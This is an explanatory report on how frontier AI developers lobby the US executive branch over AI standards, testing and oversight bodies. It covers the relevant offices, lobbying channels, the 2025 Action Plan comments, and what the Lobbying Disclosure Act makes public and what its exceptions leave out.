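# How AI developers lobby the US executive branch over AI standards and oversight bodies

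## Who makes federal AI policy when there is no AI statute

AI companies lobby the US executive branch when they try to influence what the president, the White House staff and the federal departments do about AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train general-purpose AI models, and Nvidia designs the chips used for much of that training. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. Their dealings with officials repeatedly concern what standards those models should meet and which public or private body should check whether they meet them.

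Executive officials handle AI standards and oversight because Congress has passed no law that does. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2 December 2026) describes states acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Politico reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026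 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, so the bill's future depends on the next Congress.

In everyday use, "lobbying" covers any attempt to influence a public decision, including a chief executive's phone call to a cabinet secretary about a draft order. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires paid lobbyists and their employers to register and report, uses a narrower idea. It defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about federal law, policy or programs, unless an exception applies. The chief executive's call may therefore not appear in any federal filing.

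### Five ways to make policy without Congress

Executive orders, the most visible instrument, direct federal agencies, and the president can amend or revoke them unilaterally. The order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models and a cybersecurity clearinghouse. The White House had scheduled an earlier signing for 21 May but called it off about three hours before the ceremony. Under its final provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that likes its terms cannot hold the government to them.

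Export controls have more force. The Commerce Department decides which chips and technologies may leave the country, under a general trade statute that long predates the current models. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026, Lau and colleagues report, Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The administration did not need a vote in Congress for either decision.

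The government sets terms for AI companies as a customer, through procurement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security records that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Contract terms bind only the companies that sign, but a large buyer's requirements can shape a product that other customers also use.

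Agency guidance explains how an agency interprets existing law. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement about state AI laws. Under the draft, federal regulatory schemes would override any state law that conflicted with them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to displace state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) discusses this dispute alongside an executive order of December 2025 and a White House legislative framework of March 2026, "none of them a statute". Officials can direct agencies quickly, but it is up to the courts whether they can override a state legislature without Congress.

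The last instrument is the voluntary scheme, which a company may join, decline or leave without breaking the law. Examples include the review in the June order, the agreements under which developers let the Commerce Department test models before release, and the accord on internal controls and outside audits that company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

Even a voluntary government review of AI models can burden companies. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) concede that a company which submits a model for early review ships later than a rival that does not, and that a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one. They still support the review because, they argue, officials would otherwise get access to models through back channels and on terms that change from case to case, an arrangement that Dean Ball,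 a former White House AI adviser, called "opaque and essentially lawless". They recommend legislation, since an executive policy lasts only as long as the president's current view of it. Without a statute, a company may win a policy through a few conversations and then lose it after a rival talks to the same officials.

### The offices and what they can compel

Few of the offices that companies approach can order a frontier developer to do anything. Several posts changed hands in 2026, so the table gives the date of the latest report or event that shows each person in the job.

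| Office | Power over AI | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Runs the cybersecurity clearinghouse and helps design the voluntary review; cannot make a developer join either | Scott Bessent (October 2026) |
| White House science office (OSTP) | Advises the president and drafts plans; no power over companies | Michael Kratsios (late 2025) |
| Commerce Department | Can restrict exports of chips and models | Howard Lutnick (December 2026) |
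| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce | Writes standards that companies may adopt or ignore | Arvind Raman (July 2026) |
| Testing centre (CAISI, now CAISSI), within NIST | Evaluates models that developers agree to share | Arvind Raman, acting (July 2026) |
| National Cyber Director | Advises and coordinates on cybersecurity; no power over developers | Sean Cairncross (Senate confirmation, August 2025) |
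| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Binding rules for securities markets; none for AI models as such | Paul Atkins (sworn in April 2025) |
| White House chief of staff | Controls access to the president; no regulatory power | Stephen Miller (from 9 November 2026) |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and reports to the president; not a regulator | Jay Clayton (from 4 October 2026) |

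Commerce has the strongest policy tool, export controls, and has used it against a frontier developer. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. By late June the department had imposed export controls that took Mythos and its consumer equivalent, Fable, offline, and Anthropic was negotiating with the administration to restore them, according to Mueller (2026) in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. No AI statute authorised a recall of models, but the export controls had much the same effect.

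NIST is in the same department but works through standards. A standard is a published specification, such as a definition, test method or threshold, that different people can apply and expect to get comparable results. NIST cannot punish a company for ignoring a standard, but a law, regulator or customer can make compliance a condition of something the company wants. Developers therefore care about the wording long before anyone is bound by it.

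The testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has had no permanent head since Chris Fall resigned in July and Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The White House science office matters chiefly because its staff write first drafts of policy. Its head is usually also the president's science adviser. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*, on a federal AI platform for scientific research, names Kratsios as the adviser. An executive order of 23 January 2025, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gave the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days to produce an AI action plan for the president. Such a plan does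 not bind companies, but it can set tasks for agencies.

The National Cyber Director has a role in federal decisions on AI and cybersecurity but does not make the main one. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decide when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and others. The chief of staff also acts through the National Cyber Director in helping to design the review. The NSA's designation cannot force a developer to hand over a model, and the order's review provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The binding directives the order calls for come from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and apply to the government's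 own civilian systems.

The SEC has compulsory powers over exchanges, brokers and companies that sell securities to the public, but the June order gives it no task. It is relevant because it supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, and some proposals for AI oversight take FINRA as their model. FINRA is a quasi-public body, meaning a legally private organization that performs a public function under powers or supervision that the government supplies. The key difference from a voluntary scheme is that a broker that deals with the public cannot in practice leave FINRA and keep trading, whereas an AI developer can withdraw from a testing agreement.

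The chief of staff has no regulatory power but can decide whose arguments the president hears. David Cohen, a political scientist who studies the office, told NPR that the chief of staff is a "very important gatekeeper" of the president's time and information. He said the chief of staff should also be a neutral broker among advisers, but is often the last person to talk to the president (KJZZ, *Stephen Miller will replace Susie Wiles as Trump's chief of staff*, 2026). Trump announced three days after the midterms that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles, and the appointment took effect on 9 November (CBS News, *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff*, 2026). Miller is best known for his work on immigration, and companies that had built a relationship with Wiles now have to build one with him or find another way to reach the president.

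### How the Treasury entered AI policy

The Treasury, an unusual home for AI policy, took on this role because of concerns from banks. People familiar with the talks told Mueller that financial institutions had warned Bessent early in 2026 that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure to attack, including the Federal Reserve systems through which banks pay one another. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives lack the capacity to take over all of its traffic if it fails.

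Anthropic's Mythos model made the worry urgent. On Tuesday 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks privately at the Treasury. The purpose was to make sure that banks knew of the risks and were defending their systems, according to *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters account based on two unnamed sources. Most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, according to press reports summarised in Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay's *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was invited but could not attend.

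Anthropic said it had been in continuing talks with officials about the model's abilities, and it gave only about 40 technology companies access. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox News that the government's precautions included having Anthropic hold back a public release until officials had worked matters out. Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision. The two accounts are compatible, but it is unclear from them how much of the restraint came from official pressure.

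That April, a Treasury spokesman told CBS News (*Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*) that the White House was leading an interagency task force to which the Treasury belonged. By June, Bessent was describing himself at the Economic Club of New York as "one of the point people on our AI policy". Mueller credits him with steering the administration away from a hands-off approach and helping to shape the June order, which put the clearinghouse under his department. His influence is harder to verify than his meeting with the bank CEOs, because Mueller relies on unnamed sources and the Treasury did not comment. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before the signing, found it unclear why the Treasury, rather than CISA or NIST, should run a cybersecurity clearinghouse, and suggested Bessent's "outsized" part in policy after Mythos as a possible reason. If they are right,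 the Treasury's role in AI policy depends more on Bessent's interest and his standing with the president than on any legal mandate, and it could shrink under a successor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, five days after the accord, Trump announced another centre of influence over AI policy, a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on the technology. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes his Truth Social post. The name follows a 29 September order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The testing centre's new initials reflect the same change in wording.

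Clayton, who leads the Force, became director of national intelligence in August. From 2017 to 2020 he chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA. The other leaders Mint lists are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and is a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, whose inclusion keeps the Treasury involved.

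The Force coordinates and advises. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that it answers to Trump and the chief of staff, is not meant as a conventional regulator, and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's proper role. Counted from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Wiles was chief of staff when Trump set up this reporting line, and Miller now holds that post. *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), from STL.News, a small outlet relaying Reuters, adds that the members will study how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities.

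Its members do have their own powers. The FTC can take companies to court, and the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that on 5 November the Justice Department, which can prosecute, created a task force to work with Clayton against foreign agents, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse American AI. The Force's brief also includes outreach to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Frontier developers are thus officially invited to make their case while Clayton's group is still deciding what to recommend.

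## The ways AI companies reach executive officials

Frontier developers can make their case to officials without an invitation from Clayton's group. They employ lobbyists, send their chief executives to meet officials, answer public requests for comment, let government scientists test their models, sit on advisory councils and pay dues to trade associations. People also move between the companies and the government, and companies and their leaders donate to the president's inauguration and building projects. A company will use several of these channels for a request that matters a lot to it.

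### Lobbyists and chief executives

AI companies use lobbyists for their routine dealings with agencies. Some are employees in a company's Washington office, and others work for outside firms with many clients. They follow drafts, meet agency staff, suggest wording and warn the company of upcoming decisions. This gives the company steady contact with the officials who write the drafts, many of whom stay when a cabinet secretary leaves.

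Frontier developers sharply increased their lobbying spending in 2025. In the second quarter, Anthropic reported spending $910,000 and OpenAI $620,000, according to Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. The older technology companies spent far more. According to figures from the nonprofit Issue One, relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, eight of the largest had spent $36 million partway through 2025, or about $320,000 per day that Congress was in session. Meta accounted for $13.8 million of that and had 86 lobbyists. Nvidia had spent 388% more than at the same point in 2024, and OpenAI 44% more. These totals include lobbying of Congress, and Meta lobbies on much besides AI, so they indicate a company's lobbying capacity better than its effort on any one decision.

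Unlike a lobbyist, a chief executive can commit the company during the meeting itself, for example by promising to delay a release, build a data centre or appear beside the president at an announcement. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, another chip designer, spoke in support of the AI Action Plan at its launch in July 2025. In return, the chief executive gets a chance to persuade a cabinet secretary or the president directly, sometimes before staff have drafted anything.

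Semafor reported that in 2025 OpenAI pitched the administration on government stakes in AI companies. A person familiar with the talks said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first imagined paying the returns to Americans by combining features of Alaska's oil fund, which sends residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the government seeds for children. By June 2026 two cabinet members were discussing versions of the idea. Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The similarity suggests that Altman's pitch may have influenced them, but the account rests on unnamed sources, neither OpenAI nor the departments commented, and officials had not made a decision.

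Direct access has a drawback for companies, because a president can use the same meeting to ask for something. Trump told reporters that June that he would bring together "the top 12 or 15 executives" to discuss what the industry might give back to the public. Microsoft and Meta executives were cool towards the equity idea, and Semafor's reporter expected most AI firms to keep quiet and hope that Trump would drop it. An awkward request is harder for a chief executive to put off than for a lobbyist, who can say that head office will have to consider it.

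Lobbyists have time to work through the details of a proposal. One AI lobbyist told Semafor that the equity plan "all falls apart" when tested a little, and doubted that any company would seriously try to bring it about. Such staff-level work can outlast or quietly bury what two principals agreed in person. Lobbyists also leave more of a record in federal filings than chief executives do. A chief executive's access to the White House may also be less useful elsewhere in Washington. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders who had a warm welcome at the White House and were bracing for a Democratic Congress.

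### Technical briefings and early access to models

Developers know things about their models that officials cannot easily find out. Some share that knowledge by briefing agencies or by letting government scientists test a model before release. This takes staff time and gives the company less control over what outsiders learn. In return, people who may hold classified knowledge about weapons or hacking examine the model, and the company learns early what worries officials.

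A company that takes part in voluntary government testing also gets material for its policy arguments. Anthropic (2025) told the science office in March that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had made "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. The company had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British government AI safety institutes. It also asked the administration to preserve the American institute, which became the testing centre, and to build on the testing agreements that companies had signed. The finding may well be sound, but officials were hearing about the need for a testing body from a company that had supplied both the model and much of the evidence, and they had few independent ways to check either.

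Briefings and early access do not guarantee friendly treatment, as the export controls on Mythos showed. According to Semafor's sources, senior Anthropic staff met on a Monday in June to discuss the controls with Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who handles export controls, Cairncross, and Chris Fall, then head of the testing centre. The centre had evaluated models as a partner to developers, but at this meeting Fall was on the government's side.

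### Advisory councils, careers and gifts

A seat on an advisory council gives a company's leader regular contact with officials and a say in which questions the council takes up. The main council in this field is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025 with the science adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto as co-chairs. In March 2026 he named Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, among its members. These seats last only as long as the administration wants them. Altman, Huang and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all joined a Homeland Security board on AI safety in 2024, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees on the day Trump returned to office. Federal law requires some openness about advisory committee meetings, but not about private calls.

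People who change jobs carry knowledge and acquaintances with them. An official from industry understands how developers work, and a company may find a former colleague easier to reach. Several of the officials who shaped AI policy in 2025 had such careers:

- Michael Kratsios came to the first Trump administration from the investor Peter Thiel's firm and became the country's chief technology officer. He then worked as a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, before returning in 2025 to run the science office.
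- Sriram Krishnan held product jobs at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter and was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies. Trump named him senior White House policy adviser on AI in December 2024.
- David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto and signed the Action Plan with Kratsios and the national security adviser, Marco Rubio.

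Only Sacks's case produced a prominent dispute over conflicts of interest. He served as a special government employee, a part-time status that let him keep his position at Craft. A criminal statute bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government waives the conflict in writing. The White House gave Sacks a waiver for crypto in March 2025 and later one for AI. According to the crypto waiver, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million in digital assets, at least $85 million of it attributable to him. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that he still held 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied profiting from his post. A waiver makes an official's participation lawful but does not remove the financial interest.

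People also move from government to AI companies and advocacy groups. James Burnham, a former lawyer for the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, launched a group called the AI Innovation Council in mid-2025 to promote an "America First" AI agenda, according to Transformer. Chris Lehane, who signed OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan as its head of global affairs, had worked in the Clinton White House. These careers create contacts and shared outlooks, but they do not prove that anyone did a favour for a former or future employer.

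Gifts are the bluntest channel. Meta, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration, and Altman personally gave the same amount, according to the inaugural committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission. In October 2025 the White House named Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the donors to its new ballroom. Google's subsidiary YouTube had agreed to pay $22 million towards the ballroom to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account, so Google's contribution was not simply a gift. Donors get goodwill and invitations, or at least avoid giving offence. Semafor's reporter cited the ballroom as a reason to think companies find it hard to refuse Trump. No donor list links a payment to a decision about AI, and giving to protect a company from a president is different from giving to buy a policy.

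### Trade associations

Companies also pay associations to speak for them collectively. Members contribute dues and staff time in exchange for a shared position that looks less like one firm's self-interest. An association can also press points that a member might prefer not to raise under its own name. For example, the science office requested comments on the Action Plan in early 2025. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked the administration to settle the antitrust cases against major AI investors, including the one over Google's search business (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*). Google's own submission did not mention the case. NetChoice later applauded the finished plan, according to Tech Brew.

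The frontier developers have a narrower body of their own, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that develops safety and security practices with its member firms. The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) answered the same request on 14 March 2025, a day after OpenAI and Google did. Officials could therefore hear from the same company twice, directly and through the Forum.

Some associations from other industries want the opposite of what AI developers want. In Lima-Strong's round-up, the News Media Alliance asked for disclosure when developers train on copyrighted material, and USTelecom, which represents telephone and broadband companies, wanted developers to have upfront duties to be transparent and reduce discrimination.

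### The Action Plan comments and the final text

Anyone may answer a request for comment, so this channel is the most open. A company's response enters the public record, where rivals and reporters can often read it, and may give officials ideas or wording to use. When an agency proposes a binding rule, it must consider the comments before finalizing the rule. The science office had a lighter duty because it was collecting ideas for an advisory plan.

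The science office published its request for comments on 6 February 2025 and closed it on 15 March. Six days later the law firm Mintz (2025) put the number of submissions at 8,755, a count that was evidently incomplete. On 24 April the science office posted the comments, and the White House (2025) announced that there were more than 10,000. The official page holds 10,068, after staff removed an unstated number of duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Staff also planned to consider the responses when updating the government's AI research strategy (NITRD, 2025), so one submission could influence two documents.

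Companies wrote only a small share of the submissions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 from organisations of every kind, including universities, charities and state bodies, and more than 9,000 from individuals. Anthropic sent its response on 6 March. OpenAI (2025) and Google followed on 13 March, Google with its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Meta had not published its proposals by 17 March, when *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared those of its rivals.

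The White House released the plan on 23 July. The table sets the main requests beside the final text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The table's third column lists others who made the same or similar requests.

| Request | Developer | Others | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Many organisations | Adopted, without Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 |
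| Federal capacity to test models for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Center for AI and Digital Policy | Adopted, with the testing centre in the lead |
| Sharing of threat information | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Frequent calls for public-private cooperation | Adopted as a new information-sharing centre |
| Worker training | OpenAI, Google | Amazon, Carnegie Mellon University | Adopted |
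| Faster government purchasing | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | IBM, on shared AI assistants | Partly adopted: a common purchasing system, but no quicker security approval |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Andreessen Horowitz, on federal leadership | Partly adopted: funding pressure on states, no override |
| Limits on developers' liability | OpenAI, Google | USTelecom, on dividing liability | Not adopted; a review of past FTC cases instead |
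| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Andreessen Horowitz | Absent |
| Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | Anthropic | No other developer in Meyer's comparison | Absent |

On this evidence, Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* exaggerated in reporting that the administration seemed ready to grant the big developers nearly everything except copyright exemptions. The developers did well on energy, training and testing, but got less on the legal protections that would have changed their position most.

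AI companies have asked the executive branch for relief from state AI laws. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information and models with the Commerce Department through a single "front door". In return, they would receive protection from liability, including under state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that overriding state law takes an act of Congress, and Google asked the administration to support such an act. By July, an attempt to put a moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill had failed. The White House instead told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary money and asked the communications regulator to examine whether state laws obstructed its work. It also said it did not want to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology,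 a civil liberties group, told Engadget that the result was "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty" for both states and companies.

Copyright drew the most comments. According to the IAPP, nearly all of the 9,000 or more individuals who commented worried that developers would infringe copyright when training models. OpenAI had argued that the race with China would be "effectively over" if Chinese companies could train freely on copyrighted work and American companies could not. Trump sided with the developers in his speech at the launch, but neither the number of comments nor OpenAI's forceful argument got copyright into the plan.

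OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lobbied for conflicting changes to the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era export regulation that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier. Anthropic wanted to lower the number of chips that second-tier countries could order without review, then about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s. Google complained that the rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule, which suited Google best. In its AI Action Plan, the White House promised tighter enforcement and new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment. It also backed exports of complete American AI systems to allies, a position similar to OpenAI's call for spreading "democratic AI". The administration went against Anthropic on the H20, a chip that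 Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market within existing limits, by reversing its own restriction on H20 sales shortly before the plan came out.

Some of the plan came from the administration's own politics. The IAPP found that only a few organisations had raised "woke AI", yet the White House told agencies to buy large language models only from developers that kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". It imposed this condition despite a comment from Google, one of the government's largest suppliers, urging agencies not to create special procurement requirements for products just because they contain AI.

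Some passages in the plan look borrowed directly from company submissions. OpenAI suggested that the government check foreign models for back doors, and the plan assigns that task to the testing centre. OpenAI also named electricians and heating and cooling technicians as workers the AI build-out would need, and the plan mentions both jobs. Anthropic proposed channels for sharing threat intelligence, modelled on the information-sharing centres that banks and utilities use. The White House created such a centre for AI, though it serves critical infrastructure in general and not mainly the laboratories. These parallels are weak proof of influence. The terms of the request let the government reuse submissions without attribution, so readers cannot trace a sentence to its author. Other groups also made many of the same suggestions. Just Security noted that submissions from companies, think tanks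 and civil society converged on infrastructure and energy, federal override of state laws, and export controls.

The companies also fitted their requests to what the president already wanted. OpenAI opened its letter with a line from Trump's January order, and Anthropic praised his push for more domestic energy before asking for 50 gigawatts. When a request matches a policy, the company may have adapted to the official's views as much as it influenced them.

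*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests. Holding length constant, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone by flooding them with technical information. But it measured evidence by citations, and officials may give more weight to an uncited claim by OpenAI about its own model than to a heavily footnoted comment from a university. It also excluded documents shorter than two pages, which removed thousands of comments from individuals, and did not test whose advice officials followed. The earlier research it reviews has mixed results. Some studies find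 that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while a study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The companies kept lobbying after the plan came out. On the day of its release, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, then pressed again for H20 controls and for a national standard requiring developers to report on safety testing. It also repeated that it opposed blocking state laws while Congress failed to act, which set it apart from OpenAI and Google. The December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 moved policy further from what Anthropic had asked for. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to the science office again, thanked it for consulting the industry and sent a new list of priorities for 2026. By July 2026 a majority of the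 plan's 103 recommendations had made some progress, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, but much of the work on energy, procurement and exports was unfinished, which gives the companies more reason to lobby the agencies in charge.

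## What the Lobbying Disclosure Act makes public

The science office posted the comments on the Action Plan, so anyone can read what OpenAI and Google asked for. Private approaches to officials leave a thinner record, most of which exists because of the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Congress passed the Act in 1995 after concluding that earlier lobbying laws had failed, partly because of unclear wording and weak enforcement. In the Act's text on GovInfo, the government's online library of official documents, Congress cites the need for "public awareness of the efforts of paid lobbyists" to influence both Congress and the executive branch.

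Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company that employs a lobbyist registers with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House of Representatives, and then files a quarterly report, the LD-2. The report lists the company's lobbying spending, the issues its lobbyists worked on and the agencies they contacted, but the Act does not require anyone to log meetings.

The Secretary and the Clerk also explain their interpretation of the Act in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), last revised on 28 February 2025. Their interpretation has no legal force and does not bind the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, who enforces the Act, but the two offices check filings against it.

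### Which officials count

A conversation counts as a lobbying contact only if the person on the receiving end is a covered official. In the executive branch, these officials are:

- the president and vice president;
- everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, or functions as an employee there;
- anyone in a post on the Executive Schedule, the five-level pay scale for cabinet secretaries, their deputies, agency heads and other senior appointees;
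- military officers from the rank of brigadier general or rear admiral (lower half) upward;
- certain staff in confidential or policy-making jobs.

The Executive Office includes the science office and the National Cyber Director as well as the White House staff, so a junior aide to Kratsios is a covered official just as Stephen Miller is. The Act also covers anyone functioning as an employee of the Executive Office, which is broad enough to include a part-time adviser such as Sacks. Bessent, Lutnick and Kessler (the Commerce under secretary for export controls) are covered because they hold Executive Schedule posts. The NSA director, who decides which models the June order's review applies to, is by custom a serving general or admiral, and the Act covers those ranks too.

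The Act covers few officials in the lower ranks of the departments. The Secretary and the Clerk interpret its language on policy jobs to cover only Schedule C employees, who are political appointees in confidential or policy-supporting roles. Members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of senior managers, are not covered unless they also belong to one of the other groups. The Act therefore generally does not cover career scientists at the testing centre or career export specialists at Commerce, even when they write the tests or draft the rules.

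A recent change in civil service law does not appear to alter this. In January 2025 Trump revived a plan to move career staff in policy-influencing jobs into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, where agencies can dismiss them more easily. The Act covers jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", which resembles the description of the new category, but only if they fall under 5 U.S.C. 7511(b)(2)(B). That subparagraph concerns positions that the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel office, has excepted from the competitive service. Until 1998, when Congress narrowed the reference, the Act referred to all of 7511(b)(2), including positions that the president excepts.

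Trump's order leaves the final choice of Schedule Policy/Career positions to the president, so the more natural reading is that the Act still doesn't cover these employees. The Secretary and the Clerk revised their guidance less than six weeks after the order, keeping the Schedule C reading without mentioning the new schedule. A lawyer could still argue that the personnel office in substance makes the exception, since it writes the rules for the schedule. A lobbyist who is unsure can ask the official's office, which the Act requires to say whether the official is covered.

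### Subjects and exceptions

The Act's list of subjects is broad enough that it rarely excludes a conversation about AI. The list includes legislation, nominations that need Senate confirmation, and the making of any federal rule, executive order, program, policy or position. It also includes the running of federal programs, including the negotiation of contracts, permits and licences. A suggested sentence for a draft order falls within these subjects, as does a request for permission to sell chips in China.

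The Act's 19 exceptions remove far more from disclosure. A company does not make a lobbying contact when it answers a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, by writing to the official named in the notice, or when it files a written comment in a public proceeding. Both exceptions make sense because the comments usually become public anyway.

The exception for written answers to officials' questions is harder to justify on those grounds. If a covered official asks a company for specific information, its written reply is not a lobbying contact, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it. Officials who deal with frontier models depend on developers for basic facts about what the models can do. A Treasury official might ask a developer how reliably its model finds flaws in banking software, and the answer could shape the official's view of the problem without appearing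 in any filing. The exception covers only written information, so it does not apply to the same facts given over the phone, and a reply that also recommends a policy is at least partly outside it.

Several other exceptions cover channels that AI companies use. The Act exempts participation in advisory committees governed by federal advisory committee law, so it does not cover what Huang or Zuckerberg tells officials while taking part in the president's science council. Speeches, published essays and answers that an agency compels are also exempt. When the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, the companies' replies therefore did not count as lobbying. The Act also exempts communications that a federal contract requires, which matters to developers whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Secretary and the Clerk add that a contractor cannot use this exception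 to press for a new contract or a change of policy.

The Act also exempts contacts that a company could not report without unlawfully disclosing information, and proceedings that the government must by law keep confidential. The second exemption may cover some export licensing talks, since federal law protects the contents of licence applications. Another exemption covers talks between the SEC and the self-regulatory organizations it supervises, such as FINRA, but it would not cover a similar body for AI under a different agency.

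A company may have to include the cost of an exempt communication in the lobbying spending it reports. Lobbying activities include the preparation, research and planning that go into a lobbying contact, and an exempt letter counts as a lobbying activity if it supports a later contact that is not exempt. The company does not have to report the letter itself.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

Under the Act, a person is a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time working for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. When a company uses its own staff, the company is the client, so the 20% is a share of all the time an employee works for the company.

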